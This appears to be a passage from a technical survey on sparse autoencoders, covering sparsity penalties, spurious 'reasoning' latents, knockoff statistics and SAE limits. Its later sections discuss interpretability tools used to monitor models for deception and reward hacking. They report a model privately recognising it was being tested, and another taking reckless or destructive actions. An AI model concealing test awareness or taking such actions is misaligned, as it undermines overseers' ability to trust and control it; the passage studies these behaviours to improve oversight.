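To find out how much the penalty matters, researchers would have to compare the latents that different sparsity rules produce. Paulo and Belrose compared seeds within each rule, Peng and colleagues used only TopK, and Jedryszek and Crook varied a penalty on weights. For the comparison missing from these studies, researchers would train SAEs with several sparsity rules on the same activations, with the same width and L0, and with several seeds for each rule. They would also need to give every SAE different starting values and repeat the comparison at several values of L0, since the amount of sparsity alone can change the directions.

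To measure how much the sparsity rule affects which latents an SAE learns, researchers have to compare the overlap between SAEs trained with different rules to the overlap between SAEs that differ only in their random seed. Suppose a TopK SAE and an L1 SAE share 40% of their latents. If two TopK SAEs with different seeds share only 42%, changing the rule has barely reduced the overlap. If they share 90%, the rule has a large effect.

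Researchers could also extend Gerasimov and colleagues' method to individual latents by measuring how often each one reappears in SAEs with the same sparsity rule and how often in SAEs with a different one. A latent that nearly always reappears under TopK but almost never under L1 depends on the penalty. Researchers can't learn anything about the penalty from a latent that rarely reappears even under its own rule.

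Farrell's comparison of SAEs for GPT-2 used part of this design, and its results suggested that changing the penalty added little to the usual disagreement between SAEs. The evidence is weak, though, because the SAEs differed in more than their penalty and the threshold for a match was strict.

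## When to trust a discovered concept

A latent can reappear with every seed, be absent from an untrained model, and still have the wrong label. How much this matters depends on what we mean when we call a latent real. We could mean any of four things:

1. It matches a direction that generated the activations.
2. Researchers find it again with other methods.
3. Changing it changes the model's behavior as its label predicts.
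4. It leads people to something they can check without it.

### A latent that steers well and detects badly

In the dictionary where a merged latent covers both "pet" and "dog" whenever a dog appears, the "pet" latent has exactly the right direction, so adding that direction to an activation should make the model write about pets. But the latent is inactive on every dog, so if half the pets in the texts are dogs, it misses half the pets. The merged latent, which a person would probably label "dog", is active on the right inputs but has the wrong direction.

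Comparing directions might not reveal the merge, because the merged direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to both true directions. That is just above the common threshold of 0.7, so it would count as a match for either one. Researchers also need to know the true features to make this comparison, as they do in the synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues.

Retraining with another penalty would probably not reveal the merge either, since the common penalties all reward it. A good latent can also be unstable, as was the one for country names in Supreme Court citations.

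Bal argues that only an intervention can distinguish a plausible decomposition from one the model uses. The kind of intervention matters, though. Barez and colleagues recommend testing three properties, and the two latents do well on different ones:

| Test | "Pet" latent | Merged latent, labeled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: does adding it produce the concept? | Yes | Yes |
| Necessity: does removing it remove the concept? | Not in texts about dogs | Yes |
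| Specificity: does it affect only that concept? | Yes | No, it also affects "pet" |

Steering tests only whether a latent is sufficient to produce an effect, and both latents pass. Removing the "pet" latent shows what it misses. In a text about a dog, removing it has no effect because it is already inactive and the merged latent supplies the "pet" direction.

The gap matters much less if researchers use the latent only to get ideas. Suppose a tenth of news headlines mention pets, and these average 110 clicks while the others average 100. The headlines that activate the "pet" latent average 110 clicks, and the rest average 100.5 because they include the headlines about dogs, which the latent misses. The difference is 9.5 instead of 10, so a researcher would still notice it. The researcher could then mark every headline that mentions a pet, without using the latent, and find the full difference.

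### Latents that seem to stand for reasoning

A label can also be wrong because the latent responds to something that merely accompanies the concept. To find "reasoning features", researchers often compare texts in which a model reasons step by step with other texts, and pick the latents whose activity differs most. But step-by-step texts also contain more words like "wait" and "let", so the activity of a latent for "wait" would differ too. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined this problem with a theorem and experiments in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

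The theorem describes an activation during reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g.$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", and $g$ covers everything that varies between different ways of writing the same reasoning. It is a random Gaussian vector spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of one. The dictionary contains all $k$ directions, which are perpendicular, so an L1 penalty applies soft thresholding to each. The cue keeps a strength of $a - \lambda/2$. The expected squared size of what survives from the other part is at most

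$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

The share of its squared size that the other part keeps falls very quickly as $k$ grows, because the same total is spread over more directions until almost every entry is below the threshold. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the cue keeps 81% of its squared size. By exact calculation, the other part keeps 15% if it is spread over 100 directions, 1.2% over 400 and 0.04% over 900.

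The effect also occurs with L0 and TopK. With 900 directions, an L0 penalty that selects the same latents keeps about 3% of the other part, and TopK with a $k$ of 32 keeps about 21%. Both keep the cue in full. Ma and colleagues prove a similar theorem for TopK, in which the surviving share shrinks towards zero as the number of directions grows.

All these rules lose most of $g$ because $g$ isn't sparse. If a model had a single direction for reasoning, L1 would keep that direction as easily as it keeps the cue. The theorem therefore doesn't show that SAEs miss reasoning in real models, and Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments.

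Researchers tested six language models from the Gemma and Llama families, in 22 combinations of model, layer and collection of reasoning texts. For each combination, they picked the 100 latents that best separated reasoning texts from ordinary web texts, then tried to show that those latents did not track reasoning.

The researchers first inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each latent into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the latents became significantly more active. For the remaining latents, they had the language model Gemini 3 Pro guess what each one responded to and write two kinds of counterexample. The first kind contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and counted if it activated the latent at more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning samples. The second kind paraphrased the reasoning that had activated the latent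 most, and counted if activity fell below 5% of that maximum.

The table adds up the results for the 14 combinations in the main experiments. It may count some latents more than once, since the same latent could be picked for both collections of reasoning texts.

| Stage | Latents |
|---|---|
| Picked as candidates | 1,400 |
| Little affected by inserted words | 364 |
| Tested with counterexamples | 248 |
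| Judged to track reasoning | 0 |

Many of the 248 latents responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". This is strong evidence that comparing two kinds of text mostly finds cues. The fact that none of the 248 passed the tests is less informative, because the tests are strict enough that a latent for a real concept could fail them. Absorption alone could keep a latent from responding to a paraphrase. Ma and colleagues also cut the texts into 64-token pieces, which may be too short for a latent that responds to a longer argument. Their results don't rule out latents that mix a cue with reasoning, or reasoning spread over many latents.

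The L1 penalty can't have caused most of these failures, because 12 of the 14 combinations used SAEs from GemmaScope 2, which Barez and colleagues say are JumpReLU SAEs.

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with its three top candidates, one at a time. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The first two scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so steering probably disrupted the model in general, and the results give little evidence of what the latents stand for.

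Successful steering could still seem to confirm a wrong label. For example, strengthening a latent that represents only the word "wait" makes the model write "wait" more often, and the model may then reconsider its answer because reconsideration usually follows that word. Someone who had labeled the latent "reconsidering" would see the change in behavior they predicted.

### Chance findings among thousands of latents

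If a researcher tests 32,000 latents for a link with some label and accepts a 5% chance of error each time, about 1,600 could pass by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this problem with knockoffs, a method from statistics. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent's activity. It has the same correlations with the other latents, but the researcher generates it without looking at the labels. The method has four steps:

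1. Generate a knockoff for every latent.
2. Train one classifier to predict the labels from all the latents and knockoffs together.
3. Subtract the size of each knockoff's weight from the size of its latent's weight, which gives a score $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$.
4. Find the lowest threshold $t$ that satisfies the condition below, and keep the latents that score at least $t$.

$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

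A latent that adds no information about the label is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of latents that score at least $t$ below their knockoffs is therefore an estimate of how many score at least $t$ above theirs by chance.

Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE with 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative. Of the 512 most active latents, 129 passed the threshold of 0.158. The condition allows at most 11 latents to have lost by that much. The 10% target corresponds to about 13 false discoveries among the 129, but it is an average over many repetitions, so a single run could have more.

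The guarantee also requires the knockoffs to follow the same distribution as the latents. The 10% is approximate because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, which is a poor match for latents that are often exactly zero. One of the ten highest-scoring latents, for example, was active on only 5% of inputs.

The other 75% of the latents don't necessarily represent noise or spurious correlations, although Enkhbayar concludes that they do. There is no reason to expect a latent for French text to predict whether a review is positive. A latent for praise could also fail the test if other latents carry the same information, because the method measures what each latent adds to the rest.

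The knockoff method finds associations, as Enkhbayar acknowledges, so it would not have solved the problem with reasoning features. A latent for "wait" could pass because it really is associated with reasoning texts. Knockoffs protect against associations that arise by chance, but counterexamples can show whether a latent responds to reasoning or only to a cue such as this word.

### What sparse autoencoders are good for

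Google DeepMind's interpretability team once listed scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. The argument for scaling them is that sparse features are a testable scientific hypothesis, and that testing has already led to improvements. Researchers found shrinkage and largely removed it, and the most common latents in small SAEs tend to persist in larger ones.

Zhao objects that there is no general theorem proving that the recovered features are a model's unique and complete set of concepts. Finding sparse features for some behaviors also doesn't imply that every behavior has a compact explanation. Zhao warns of a loop in which people read too much into latents, strong claims pass weak tests, and those claims influence which data researchers collect next. Supporters can reply that a hypothesis can be useful without a uniqueness theorem, as long as its predictions pass tests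 like those of Ma and colleagues.

Hindupur and colleagues showed that an SAE can miss concepts whose shape doesn't suit its encoder, and Lubana and colleagues made a similar argument about time. Some hold that each method reveals only what it assumes. The best reply is that an assumption can't produce a result by itself. Five types of SAE all learned latents for particular days of the week, so something in the model or the text must have shaped those latents. But all five assume that activations are sums of single directions, so their agreement can't confirm that assumption.

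In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did poorly on the practical task of detecting harmful requests to a chat model, including those disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on a similar number from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

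A simple linear classifier on the model's activations was nearly perfect, even on new prompts. A classifier that used a single latent from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 latents it could, but it did clearly worse than the linear classifier on new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of that gap. A linear classifier also did worse on the SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the SAE had probably discarded relevant information.

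Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority. They also doubted that a model has a set of "true concepts" to find, and argued that an imperfect tool would still be worthwhile if it did something useful. The best defense of SAEs here, which they raise themselves, is that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. In that case, the SAE worked as intended and the linear classifier combined many concepts. They also found SAEs fairly helpful for noticing flaws in their data, such as a formatting difference that revealed which prompts were harmful.

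*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses across 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing the names of basketball players. Classifiers trained on latents did no better than those trained directly on activations, even when there was little data or some labels were wrong.

In their position paper, Peng and colleagues attribute these failures to the kind of task. They think SAEs are best at finding concepts nobody has named, but detecting or steering a concept requires someone to name it first. For example, Movva and colleagues used an SAE to find concepts that predict how many people engage with a headline. The resulting hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from other methods, including prompting a language model, and people rated them as more helpful.

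Lindsey and colleagues used a closely related method to study how a language model writes rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", a unit for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes, and interventions supported the idea.

Peng and colleagues add that an unreliable latent does little harm in such work, because researchers can check the concept without it. However, a check can only catch a false lead. If the penalty has left a concept without a latent, researchers have nothing to check and won't know they missed it.

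The division between known and unknown concepts is also not clear-cut. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods were about as good as SAEs at identifying spurious correlations and poor-quality data, which are discovery problems. Peng and colleagues point to newer work in which SAEs compare better on known concepts, and they don't claim that SAEs are useless for such concepts.

### How Anthropic uses latents to assess its models

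Monitoring a model for deception means looking for a known concept, and the evidence for SAEs is weakest for that task. Anthropic still uses SAE latents in its safety assessments, along with other methods. In the Claude Opus 4.6 audit, it also tried activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence each other and the output.

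In the same audit, the company also used a method with no sparsity penalty. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt. A natural language autoencoder compresses activations into text instead of a few active latents, so its agreement with an SAE would be better evidence than agreement between two SAEs.

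*White-Box Interpretability* reports that Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview and used gradients to identify the latents that mattered most. A gradient estimates how the output would change if a latent changed slightly, so it approximates the effect of an intervention without performing one. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic chose latents by comparing contrasting examples of concepts such as deception and reward hacking. Ma and colleagues found that this kind of selection often picks up cues.

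In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware these actions are transgressive. If that conclusion depends on latents, it also depends on whether their labels are accurate. One latent in Mythos Preview was labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A latent that only responds to words about hacking and damage could be active during the same actions, even if the model doesn't represent them as wrong.

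A scoring rule in the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card comes close to requiring further evidence (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong). An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10 for states such as awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more requires internal evidence that connects the state to a concrete choice. For awareness of being tested, 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

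The post's complaint is that the card hardly estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. A connection that a judge finds in a transcript doesn't show that the model would have chosen differently without the awareness. Anthropic had run a more direct test in 2025. Its researchers inhibited Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested and measured the effects on the model's behavior in two kinds of test scenario (*Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*).

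### What to report about a discovered concept

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a physics paper, offers useful terms for how thoroughly a latent has been tested. A latent associated with a concept is only a "candidate". It becomes "validated" if it survives further tests against matched controls. It becomes "causal" if the effect of changing it on a particular output is large enough, exceeds the effect of the controls, and is specific to the concept. The rules for each step are fixed, so a researcher can't relax them for a latent that looks interesting.

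A report on an SAE latent also has to describe the method well enough for readers to judge whether the latent came from the model or from a choice the researchers made. Each item below addresses an error found in earlier experiments.

| What to report | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty, and the rule for when a latent is active | Mistaking an effect of the rule, such as shrinkage, for a property of the model |
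| L0, and whether the latent survives a higher and a lower value | Blended directions when too few latents can be active |
| Width, and whether the latent survives a change of width | Hedging in narrow SAEs and absorption in wide ones |
| Number of seeds, and how often the latent reappears | A latent that depends on random starting values |
| Overlap under a second penalty, compared with overlap between seeds | Blaming the penalty for ordinary disagreement, or missing its effect |
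| The same analysis with a partly random SAE and an untrained model | Giving training credit for a result that appears without it |
| Effects of adding and removing the latent, compared with control latents | A latent the model doesn't use, or one that affects other concepts too |
| Tests on cues without the concept, and on the concept without its usual cues | A label for the wrong thing, or a latent with gaps |
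| Number of latents searched, and how the researchers chose this one | A match that arose by chance |

Some uses require only part of the list. If researchers use a latent only to form a hypothesis about which headlines people click on, testing that hypothesis separately on headlines can replace most of it. If a reviewer treats an inactive "avoiding suspicion" latent as a sign of safety, the most important figure is how often the latent is inactive when the concept is present. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing SAEs with other methods whenever safety depends on the result. For a known concept, the linear classifier that did so well for Smith and colleagues is an obvious method to compare against.
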